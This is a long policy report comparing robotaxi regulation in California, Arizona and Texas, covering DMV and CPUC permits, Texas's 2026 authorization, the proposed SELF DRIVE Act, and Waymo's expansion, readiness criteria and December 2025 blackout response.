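From 2028, cities will also be able to penalize companies whose driverless cars block emergency crews. SB 1246, a state law passed in 2026, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when an automated vehicle obstructs responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Thirty minutes is a long time at a fire, and a company whose car delayed a fire engine for ten minutes would face no penalty under this provision. Still, the law lets cities act on an incident themselves, which San Francisco could not do in 2023.

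### One agency or two

The best argument for a second agency is that carrying passengers raises its own problems. The DMV's safety case touches on some of them, such as misuse and communication with people, but none of its fourteen elements is specifically about harassment, complaints or children riding alone. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo about children, a subject that a reviewer of driving performance could easily have overlooked.

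The CPUC also gives outsiders a public forum. It publishes the applications, the protests and the company's replies, and its staff must explain in writing why they rejected an objection. But because the grounds for protest are narrow, the process works better for finding gaps in a safety plan than for debating how robotaxis affect a city. If a transit agency is worried about blocked trolley tracks, for example, the CPUC tells it that the issue belongs with the DMV, which doesn't need the city's consent either.

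The main argument against this process is that it can take a long time. Cruise objected to the Tier 3 procedure in 2020, warning of how long it could take to get permits from both agencies, according to All Global News' *Robotaxi companies get the green light to charge for rides in California*. The filing dates in the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* support this concern. Cruise waited about seven months for its first driverless deployment permit, and Waymo waited about eight. Staff approved Waymo's next two expansions in 42 and 54 days, but took 198 days to approve the expansion that included San Diego.

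The DMV approved that expansion on November 21, 2025, so Waymo could legally have sent empty cars around San Diego for almost nine months before it could sell a driverless ride there. Waymo caused some of the wait by not filing with the CPUC until late January. CPUC staff then took three months to ask about children and outages, and Waymo answered in two weeks. The final protest period closed on May 28, and CPUC approval came eleven weeks later. Much of this delay looks avoidable without abolishing the second review. Staff could ask their questions at the start, or review the passenger plan while the DMV is still considering the new area.

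Some of the duplication is harder to defend. Zoox, whose vehicles have no controls for a human driver, needed an exemption from parts of the CPUC's 19-point inspection because its cars lack windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors and a speedometer. Nobody contested the request, but under the pilot rules, staff could grant it for only one year, renewable once.

The CPUC's separate review of passenger safety seems worth keeping, provided it is quicker. A more serious weakness than its slowness is that no agency has to weigh a city's evidence about its streets before approving a larger service. The DMV's 2026 rules on emergency lines and off-limits areas deal with only part of San Francisco's complaint.

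### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CPUC opened a new rulemaking on automated passenger service on August 28, 2025. In September 2026 Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a first set of changes in a draft of the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). None would alter the four permits or the rules on fares.

The draft would end the routine renewal of exemptions like Zoox's and clarify that a company needs no exemption for equipment its car isn't legally required to have. It would also require companies in the driverless pilot and drivered deployment programs to publish their operating domains, as driverless deployment companies already do. Tesla argued that these domains contain trade secrets. Baker responded by limiting disclosure to a map, a list of places, hours, road types, weather and speeds.

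Los Angeles's transportation department wanted companies to complete another 30 days of operation after certain changes, such as a move onto freeways. Waymo replied that the 30-day rule was meant to give newcomers experience on the road, which a company already in service has. Baker sided with Waymo. Waymo's argument is weaker for freeways than for another district of similar streets, because experience at 25 miles per hour is a poor guide to merging at 65. But the DMV already reviews each new road type, so the CPUC would be repeating the DMV's work.

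The largest change concerned airports, where the CPUC had barred driverless pilot services altogether. The September draft would have admitted them once the company had the airport's written permission, a DMV-approved domain that covered the airport, a safety plan that addressed the airport's particular risks, and a written notice from CPUC staff. In early December the commissioners voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports and dropped the CPUC's own approval step, according to Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*. Airports must still agree to the service. Baker's draft left the rules on children riding alone for a later decision.

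## Arizona and Texas: permission on the company's own statement

If Larkspur had taken its ten hatchbacks to Phoenix instead of Sacramento, it could have sent them out with empty driver's seats without driving any test miles first. Arizona requires a company to file two documents, and the law doesn't provide for the state to approve either one. Texas required no filing until May 2026. It now requires an authorization for commercial service, which it must grant to any company that completes the application.

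### Arizona's two documents

The requirements are in the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, section 28-9702 of the state's code. Larkspur would first write a law enforcement interaction plan and send it to the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) and the Department of Public Safety, the state police. The plan serves the same purpose as California's First Responder Interaction Plan and must cover every element of a protocol that the state police issued on May 14, 2018.

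Larkspur would also send ADOT a written statement, acknowledging that:

- where federal law requires it, the automated driving system complies with federal law and safety standards, and the car carries the certification labels, with a reference to any exemption
- the car will reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails and can no longer drive in its operating domain
- the car can obey Arizona's traffic laws, and whoever files the statement may get the ticket if it doesn't
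- the car meets the state's rules on title, registration, licensing and insurance

California requires similar assurances but also requires companies to explain them. Arizona would not require Larkspur to describe how its cars reach a minimal risk condition, how it tested them or where they can drive. The statement's most practical effect may be to give the police someone to ticket when a car has no driver.

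If Larkspur filed nothing, ADOT could immediately send a cease and desist letter, which would keep the driverless cars off public roads until both documents arrived. The section sets no fine for starting without them.

Larkspur could also charge fares from the first day. A driverless ride service follows the rules for ordinary ride-hailing companies, except those that make sense only for a human driver. Abruzzo (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona*, lists the main requirements as registering the business, showing the license plate number and fees in the app, and carrying extra insurance. No second agency reviews a passenger safety plan, whereas the CPUC does in California.

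### The Tempe crash and the 2021 law

Arizona's system began with executive orders. The legislature had failed to pass bills on automated vehicles in 2012 and 2013, so Governor Doug Ducey set the terms for testing in August 2015. Uber moved its test cars from San Francisco to Arizona in December 2016, after the California DMV revoked their registrations because Uber would not apply for a testing permit. The Arizona Department of Transportation counted the lack of special permits and licenses among the state's attractions in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016).

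Ducey signed a second order on March 1, 2018. It introduced the written statement for cars with nobody inside and made companies liable for traffic tickets, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

On the night of March 18, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, and ADOT's oversight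 of testing.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its program there in May. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company.

The new written statement could not have prevented Herzberg's death, since it applied only to cars without a driver. The NTSB recommended that Arizona also require companies that test with a safety driver to apply for a permit. Each company would explain how it planned to deal with inattentive drivers, and a group of experts would evaluate the plan before the state issued the permit. The legislature did not adopt this recommendation in its 2021 law, House Bill 2813. A company may still test in Arizona with any licensed driver who is able to take over, and the section that allows this sets no requirements for the driver's training or record.

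ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* describes the 2021 law as codifying much of the 2018 order, but the legislature changed how the state withdraws permission. Under the order, Arizona would suspend or revoke permission for a violation of any applicable law, according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center, a federal information service. The 2021 law requires ADOT to follow a longer procedure.

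### Arizona's powers once a car is on the road

ADOT can begin that procedure if it has evidence that a car is probably not in "safe mechanical condition" and is likely to endanger people. Under the 2021 act, ADOT first asks the company for information, which it may provide in documents, at a meeting or through a demonstration. If ADOT then concludes that the car is dangerous, it sends a notice, with its reasons and evidence, that it intends to suspend the car's registration or restrict its operation.

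The company can avoid the penalty by certifying that it has dealt with the problem and explaining how, unless ADOT finds the certification untrue. A company that disputes the finding has ten days to request a hearing, which must take place within sixty days of the request.

"Mechanical condition" is a test better suited to worn brakes than to software that misjudges where a pedestrian is going. The act mentions adjustments to the automated driving system as a possible remedy, so legislators probably meant to include software, but a company could argue otherwise. The procedure also works through a vehicle's registration, whereas a software fault can affect every car in a fleet.

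ADOT may also struggle to detect problems, because the law requires no regular reports on mileage, collisions or stalled cars. Abruzzo, who manages the department's relations with outside groups, told an audience in September 2025 that metrics for data collection were "vital". She listed reporting requirements as a possible next step for the state.

Legislators have tried to tighten the law twice. Arizona Senate's *autonomous vehicles* (2025), or SB 1466, would have banned paid passenger trips in automated vehicles and required a human safety operator in any that carried goods. BillTrack50 lists the bill as dead since June 27, 2025.

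Senator Bolick introduced SB 1417, the Arizona Senate's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026), which was much closer to the California model. ADOT would have approved each company's operating domain and service area. Companies would have had to carry $5 million in insurance and report their miles, collisions and near misses every quarter, and their cars would have had to pass tests involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. The bill would have gone further than California's testing rules by requiring ADOT's approval for any software update that materially changed the system.

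FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, shows no action on SB 1417 after its second reading in the Senate on January 28, 2026. The bill almost certainly died when the legislature adjourned. The Intermodal Association of North America lists other Arizona bills that died at adjournment on June 13.

### Texas's new authorization

Texas's 2017 law required even less of companies. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, includes the old wording it deletes. Under that wording, a car could drive itself with nobody inside if it could obey traffic law, complied with federal law, and had a recording device, registration and insurance. Its owner could tell the state that the car was automated but didn't have to.

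Officially, the 2025 bill was about whether contractors become employees when a trucking company requires safety equipment. The sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) gives this purpose and does not mention driverless vehicles. The House passed the bill 96 to 42, and the Senate accepted the House's version 30 to 1. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) has enforced the authorization since May 28, 2026.

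A company needs the authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially in a Level 4 or 5 vehicle without a human driver. Private owners don't need one, and neither do companies that keep a driver in the car. A company that tests driverless cars without passengers or cargo doesn't seem to need one either, based on the statute's wording.

TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains the application. The company gives its contact details and acknowledges that each vehicle:

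- can obey Texas traffic law
- has a recording device
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails
- has a Texas title and registration
- carries the insurance that the law requires for its type and use

The company must also certify that the Texas Department of Public Safety has its plan for first responders.

TxDMV must approve an application once it has verified that the application is complete. The authorization is free and never expires, but the company must report material changes to its information within 30 days. Running a commercial service without an authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense. This penalty is stronger than Arizona's letter.

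A company that sells rides also needs an ordinary ride-hailing permit. The legislature exempted automated cars from the ride-hailing rule that requires four doors, and it excused driverless services from the state's accessibility pilot program.

Texas now has a public list of driverless vehicles as a result of the authorization. In mid-June, Waymo had 577 vehicles on it and Avride, another driverless-car developer, had 317, according to the Serbian news item *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026). By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxi, including 285 on a single day (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders had logged only 518 of them, so the list is a better guide to how many cars a company is allowed to run than to how many are in service.

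### Complaints and suspensions in Texas

Anyone can now look up a company's authorization and file a safety complaint online, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). But the department may act on dangerous driving only if the driving has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) defines serious bodily injury as death, a substantial risk of death, serious permanent disfigurement, or a lasting loss of bodily function.

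In March 2026 a Waymo car in Houston tried to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A repeat would arguably meet the standard, but blocking a bus lane for half an hour would not, and the police could only write a ticket for it.

If TxDMV decided that Larkspur's cars were dangerous, it would send Larkspur a notice with its evidence, the proposed penalty, and a reasonable deadline for fixing the problem. Larkspur could end the matter by fixing the problem and certifying the fix. If it didn't, TxDMV would issue a decision, and Larkspur would have ten days to request a review. TxDMV would then have ten days to complete the review, and the suspension or restriction would take effect only after that.

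Larkspur could then demand a hearing before a separate state office. If that office didn't hold the hearing within 60 days of TxDMV's final determination, Larkspur would automatically get its authorization back.

TxDMV can suspend an authorization immediately only when a company fails to keep its documents up to date, so its remedy for a car that might kill someone is slower.

### The three states side by side

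Arizona bars counties, cities and towns from imposing any tax, fee or other requirement on automated vehicles. Airports may charge the same kind of fees that similar services pay and may choose the pickup spots. Texas bars cities from regulating how automated vehicles operate, and bars state agencies from treating them worse than other vehicles. Austin had no permit of its own to withdraw when Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses there.

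The states also differ in how much the public can learn. California requires companies with testing permits to submit their mileage, so the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) could report that they had driven more than 9 million miles in a year. Arizona and Texas do not require companies to submit the figures needed for such a total.

| | California | Arizona | Texas |
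|---|---|---|---|
| Required earlier stage | Testing with a safety driver, then driverless testing | None | None |
| Miles | 50,000 at each testing stage for light vehicles | None | None |
| Safety case | Required at every stage | None | None |
| Public comment | The DMV gives notice at least 30 days before approving driverless deployment. Anyone may protest a CPUC application on limited grounds. | None | None beforehand. The public may file complaints afterward. |
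| Data reports | Monthly during testing and quarterly after deployment, with separate quarterly reports to the CPUC | None on a regular schedule | None on performance. Companies keep their application details current. |
| Power to restrict | The DMV can suspend a permit or limit area, hours and fleet size. | ADOT can suspend a registration or restrict operation after giving notice and time to correct the problem. | TxDMV can suspend or restrict an authorization after giving notice and time to correct the problem, if serious injury has resulted or is likely. |
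| Role of cities | Companies must notify them, but they have no veto. | The state bars local requirements, except at airports. | The state bars local regulation. Local police enforce traffic law. |

A federal order also requires companies in all three states to report certain crashes to NHTSA, so Arizona and Texas have some crash data. They still lack the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate.

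### Tesla under both systems

Tesla already runs driverless cars in Austin and has started service in Dallas and Houston, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026), which cites the company's shareholder reports.

Since July 2025, Tesla has offered rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with human drivers using its driver-assistance software. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* reported in early 2026 that the company held only the California DMV's permit for testing with a safety driver and had not applied for another. Tesla had recorded no test miles in the state for the sixth year in a row, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*.

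The mileage minimum is very unlikely to be what keeps Tesla from applying, because a fleet as large as its Texas one could drive 50,000 miles in a day if each car covered about 45. California would also require a safety case and regular reports on collisions and system failures. CBT News reported that Tesla criticized the DMV's proposed rules in written comments.

California's stricter rules have kept a person at the wheel of every Tesla taxi in the state, but they have also left the public with less information about Tesla's service than about Waymo's. A CPUC official confirmed to Electrek (2026) that Tesla does not have to follow the reporting rules for automated vehicles. Those rules do not apply to driver-assistance software, even when the company calls its service a robotaxi. Texas can count Tesla's driverless cars but does not require Tesla to report how they perform.

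The Cybercab also shows a weakness in relying on a company's own statement. To get its Texas authorization, Tesla had to acknowledge that its vehicles comply with federal law. If NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's cars in Austin found a violation, TxDMV would have no express power to suspend the authorization on the ground that the original statement was false. It could, however, request an updated statement and suspend the authorization if Tesla didn't supply one.

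### Easy entry and later enforcement

Norman (2025) defends Arizona's approach in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane*, written for the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank. He points out that 42,514 people died on American roads in 2022. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, a slow permit process leads to more deaths. Norman wants states to let companies proceed by default, so that people who favor restrictions have to justify them. He also argues that companies need one predictable set of rules in each state, and says that California's process has taken more than two years.

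Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. A serious crash can end a program, as it did Uber's in Arizona. Systems also meet conditions on public roads that their designers did not foresee, so a state that allows driverless cars early may get better systems sooner.

Norman's best evidence is Waymo's record in Phoenix, where it has built a large service. He cites 81% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 78% fewer that caused injuries, than average human drivers would have had. But these are Waymo's own figures, and Arizona law did not require the company to produce them. They also cover only one company. Arizona would accept the same written statement from a newcomer that had never driven a mile, and we could infer very little about the newcomer's cars from Waymo's record.

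A state that lets companies start easily has to find out quickly when something goes wrong. Arizona and Texas rely heavily on police, complaints, news reports and federal crash data to find problems. When they find one, they generally have to give the company time to correct it before taking action. This is fair for a minor fault and protects companies from arbitrary shutdowns. It is much harder to defend when a fleet with a dangerous fault keeps driving while the company and the state argue.

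A June 2026 poll found that Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*). Driverless trucks have made the debate more heated. The industry promises to save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics fear crashes and lost jobs (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

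Arizona and Texas could keep entry easy while requiring quarterly mileage and incident reports and allowing immediate suspension in an emergency. The reporting would probably add little work for established companies, since those that also operate in California already compile most of these figures. The reports would give the state information to act on once driverless trips begin, though they would not replace a review before the first one.

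### What the SELF DRIVE Act would change

Congress could replace much of this variation with one national system. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House on February 5, 2026, would set federal safety requirements for automated vehicles, override state laws on them, and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Manufacturers would have to write a safety case. The bill would also create a national repository for crash and mileage reports, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Bill Overview*.

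A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on February 10 to send the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*). Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the bill as in committee.

The bill would require companies in Arizona and Texas to write a safety case and report their mileage for the first time. In California, the DMV could lose much of its power to demand more than the federal minimum. In January, Brooks (2026) told the subcommittee that the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had "grave concerns" about such a broad claim of federal authority.

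How much California would lose depends on the bill's wording. In the version that Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes, a state could not prohibit the sale or introduction of an automated vehicle "in whole or in part" if the manufacturer had a safety case that met federal requirements. A flat ban on driverless cars would clearly be illegal. California would probably argue that its 50,000-mile minimums only regulate how companies use the cars, while manufacturers would call them a partial ban, and a court might have to decide.

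## How an approved operating domain is widened: Waymo's expansion

Suppose Larkspur has its deployment permit for the city streets of central Sacramento, and its customers keep asking for rides to the airport, a freeway drive away. Its cars aren't allowed to take them, because the permit covers only the operating domain that the DMV approved. Larkspur needs an amendment to go beyond it.

Waymo has widened its California domain repeatedly since it began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023. Its largest expansion, which won final approval in August 2026, covers 18 counties.

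### The seven changes

The California DMV requires a company with a driverless testing permit to apply before it makes any of seven changes:

- moving to a different SAE level
- driving on a new type of road
- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- driving in a new geographic area
- changing the days or hours of operation
- removing or modifying a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in dense fog
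- adding a different make or model of vehicle

The application costs $70. The company must have driven 25,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver throughout the operating domain, half the minimum for a first driverless permit. The minimum is also halved for heavy trucks, to 250,000 miles, but stays at 10,000 for low-speed shuttles. The company must report its mileage and the past year's system failures, collisions and hard braking. It must also notify local authorities again and submit its plan and training program for first responders.

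The same seven changes appear in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, and a company may not put any of them into service until the DMV approves. An amendment costs $3,275. It requires an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation, and 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain, with or without a safety driver. Trips with paying passengers don't count toward those miles, because the company makes them under its deployment permit. A first application must also include the past year's collisions and hard braking. An amendment doesn't have to include these, although the DMV can request more information.

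The minimum mileage doesn't depend on how difficult the change is. Larkspur would need 25,000 miles whether it wanted to start service an hour earlier or start using freeways. The DMV can ask harder questions about freeways, so Larkspur would have to justify that change mainly through its safety case.

The DMV adopted these requirements in April 2026. It approved all the Waymo expansions described below before then, under rules that required neither a minimum mileage nor a safety case.

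### Waymo's steps in a new city

Waymo starts with a small fleet that is closed to the public and driven at first by human specialists, according to the company's account of its road trips (Waymo, 2023). In Detroit, San Diego and Las Vegas, it planned to map and test before offering public rides (eWeek, *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas*, 2025).

The system then drives with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company compares the system's performance in the new city with "a proven baseline" and looks for local differences. Waymo adjusts the software where necessary and checks the result in simulation and on the road. The company added that these differences were becoming fewer with every city.

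Next, the specialist leaves the car and employees ride in it. Waymo then admits members of the public from a list of people who have expressed interest, and finally anyone with the app. In November 2025, Waymo announced that it would take the specialists out of its Dallas cars within weeks. It took its first public riders there in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone on August 4. By then, nearly 150,000 people had ridden.

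Waymo repeats some of these steps when it adds a new condition or vehicle. It described driverless tests on Dallas freeways as the last step before offering those routes to the public. In July it began running the Hyundai IONIQ 5, a model new to its fleet, with a specialist aboard.

How many of these steps are voluntary depends on the state.

| Waymo's step | In California | In Texas |
|---|---|---|
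| Specialists drive by hand and map the streets | Waymo's choice | Waymo's choice |
| Waymo tests in simulation and on closed courses | The DMV requires controlled tests before a company tests on public roads. | Waymo's choice |
| The system drives with a specialist at the wheel | Waymo needs a drivered testing permit. Since April 2026, a wider domain has also required 25,000 test miles. | Waymo's choice |
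| Employees ride with nobody at the wheel | Waymo needs a DMV permit that covers the area. Limiting the rides to employees is its own choice. | Waymo's choice |
| The public rides | Paid rides need CPUC approval. Waymo chooses who rides first. | Commercial service has needed a state authorization since May 28, 2026. |

Waymo had been carrying the public in Dallas for three months before Texas required any authorization. No state discussed here requires the employee-only stage. It is a sensible precaution for passengers, since employees know what they are riding in and can report faults. It does less for pedestrians, who encounter the same driverless car whether its passengers are employees or members of the public.

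### Waymo's readiness criteria

Before each of these steps, Waymo decides for itself whether the system is ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that Waymo may introduce new software, widen the domain or remove the safety driver only if doing so creates no unreasonable risk, and that it delays the step if its analysis reveals critical problems. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo staff, describes the twelve criteria behind that judgment.

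| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How the system handles conflicts that other road users start |
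| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in test scenarios and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity scenarios | Situations that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
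| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending the service |

To assess collision avoidance, Waymo tests the system in conflicts that another road user causes, such as a car running a red light. It compares the system's performance with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. The system must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. To predict collision risk, Waymo combines data on real collisions and near misses with simulations of how such events could have turned out.

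Each method has an owner, who reports on the new release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to loosen them after the results are known. No single criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

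The board also decides how a release proceeds. It can leave out a condition such as denser fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities. A city with less predictable weather might get fewer miles at first. These controls are finer than those in the DMV's permit, which mostly sets the outer limits of where and when the cars may drive.

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the criteria to software updates that affect safety, as well as to new areas and vehicles. The DMV's list of changes does not include such updates.

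The weakness is that everyone who makes the decision works for Waymo, and outsiders cannot check the result. Favarò and colleagues published no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Readers can learn that Waymo compares its cars with an attentive human driver, but not how well the cars must perform relative to that driver for the board to approve.

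### From Phoenix to fourteen cities

Waymo's driverless service began in the suburbs around Chandler, southeast of Phoenix, and opened to the public in 2020. By March 2022 it had served thousands of people in Arizona, and Waymo employees in San Francisco were starting to take driverless rides, according to the company's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022). Paid driverless rides in San Francisco began about a year and a half later.

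The CPUC gives the dates of the later California approvals in its August 2026 decision.

| Area added for paid driverless service | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 10, 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
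| The rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border | November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 |

Waymo grew faster elsewhere. In November 2025 it removed the specialists from its cars in Miami and said it would do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks. A company executive told The Robot Report that these five cities doubled the number where Waymo operated without a specialist. In January 2026 Waymo was selling more than 450,000 driverless rides a week across California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. Waymo says the first public rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando took place on February 24, 2026, and that it started in Nashville on April 7.

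By March 2025 Waymo's California permit covered freeways and every speed limit, but the company has been hesitant to drive on freeways. It stopped using them from May to late July 2026 after videos showed its cars driving badly in construction zones (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

Waymo added airports one at a time, because each airport decides for itself whether to allow the service. In January 2026 Waymo could serve five in California: San Francisco, San José, Palo Alto, San Carlos and Santa Monica. By that summer it was also testing at airports in Nashville and Dallas.

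Waymo has also changed its fleet. For years its driverless service in California used only the electric Jaguar I-PACE. In 2026 it added the Ojai, formerly called the Zeekr, which uses the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo designed this system with snowier roads in mind and trained it in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York before taking it to Denver. Waymo's approved domain in California still excludes roads with widespread snow or ice.

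By mid-September 2026, Waymo had started public rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 cities. Its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. It had not yet started public rides in Las Vegas.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. After a CPUC judge asked what had happened, Waymo (2026) reported in a filing that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

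A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours of the outage. At around 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume and the assistants fell behind. Some cars sat at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

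The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, leaving fewer than 64 in which somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that the total includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic. It knew of two cars that first responders moved by hand but declined to speculate about the wider effect on emergency crews.

Each car was cautious, as a passenger would want at a dark intersection, but too many of them needed help at once. A fleet of ten cars could have driven through the same blackout without overwhelming anyone, so its record would not have shown the problem that several hundred cars would cause.

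The seven changes don't cover this problem. Once its cars were deployed, Larkspur could grow from ten to a thousand of the same model without having to first show the DMV that its remote assistants could keep up.

Waymo's criteria cover improper stops and strandings, with targets that account for the size of the deployment. Waymo had published those criteria months before the blackout, so listing these problems was not enough to prevent them. The company has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that its cars there request help less often. Waymo told the CPUC that the episode raised no issue requiring new rules.

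### The 18-county approval

The DMV approved Waymo's largest expansion on November 21, four weeks before the blackout, so it did not yet know how the fleet would behave in one.

The amendment changed only the area and the vehicle. The rest of the domain stayed as the DMV had approved it in March 2025, according to *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo's application to the CPUC. That domain already included all types of road, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, so adding San Diego also gave Waymo permission to drive on a freeway there in thick fog at three in the morning. Waymo can set tighter limits and change them when it likes, and it told the CPUC that it might restrict its cars at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather.

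On January 28, 2026, Waymo sent the CPUC a revised passenger safety plan that covered the Ojai and the larger territory. In it, Waymo also described a team that prepares for events affecting riders and the fleet, and said it was looking for ways to coordinate more closely with local emergency managers.

Twenty-nine organizations and individuals wrote in support, including groups for blind people, bicycle coalitions, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Most stressed safety or access. The only two protests, from San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee, failed because they raised matters outside the review.

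The CPUC suspended the request until June 27 for further review, and later extended the suspension to September 25, as Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) noted. Such a suspension only gives staff more time, and it did not affect Waymo's existing service.

On May 1 the staff asked for more detail on two subjects, one of which was how Waymo stops children from riding alone. In a separate proceeding, Waymo had been urging the CPUC to lift its ban on such rides, arguing that the risks were much like those of ride-hailing and public transit.

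The other subject was the safety of riders during "operational disruptions", a concern that the December blackout had already raised. In its supplement of May 15, Waymo described its incident teams, how it would limit an ongoing disruption, and what it would tell passengers. Eight more letters of support arrived, and no one filed a protest.

The CPUC approved the plan on August 14, and paid driverless service in the new areas became legal the same day. Its staff had reviewed only the safety plan and left questions about the driving to the DMV. The staff read their powers correctly, but this meant that the CPUC reviewed Waymo's plans after the blackout with no say over the driving, which the DMV had approved before the blackout.

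### The area permitted and the area served

Before the expansion, Waymo's permit limited its driverless service to the San Francisco Peninsula and San José in Northern California, and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in Southern California, according to CBS News. The new territory runs from Sonoma County to the Mexican border.

Waymo did not start service across the whole approved area in August. It promised to expand gradually, guided by its safety framework, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*. San Diego would come first, while the company continued validating its technology in Sacramento. Expansion also had practical limits, because a robotaxi service needs depots and charging stations, as *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (Curry, 2026) explained.

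Waymo had used some of the wait to prepare. In July, while the CPUC was still reviewing its plan, the company announced that employees would soon ride in driverless cars in San Diego, where the DMV already allowed the cars to drive without anyone at the wheel. Members of the public began riding within about a month of the CPUC's decision.

The gap between the two areas is good for safety if Waymo uses it to test its cars properly in each new place. But Waymo won't need another approval from either agency to start in Sonoma, provided it stays within the approved domain and safety plan. Its own Safety Board will decide whether the cars are ready for those roads, and the chance for people in Sonoma to comment may have passed long before the first car arrives.

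### What carried over from one city to the next

Waymo has relied on its earlier record at every stage. In an early application to run driverless cars in California, it cited 5 million miles on public roads and its driverless cars in metropolitan Phoenix. Its *Advice Letter 0002* (2024), which sought approval for Los Angeles, cited more than 7 million driverless miles. By August 2026 the figure was 220 million.

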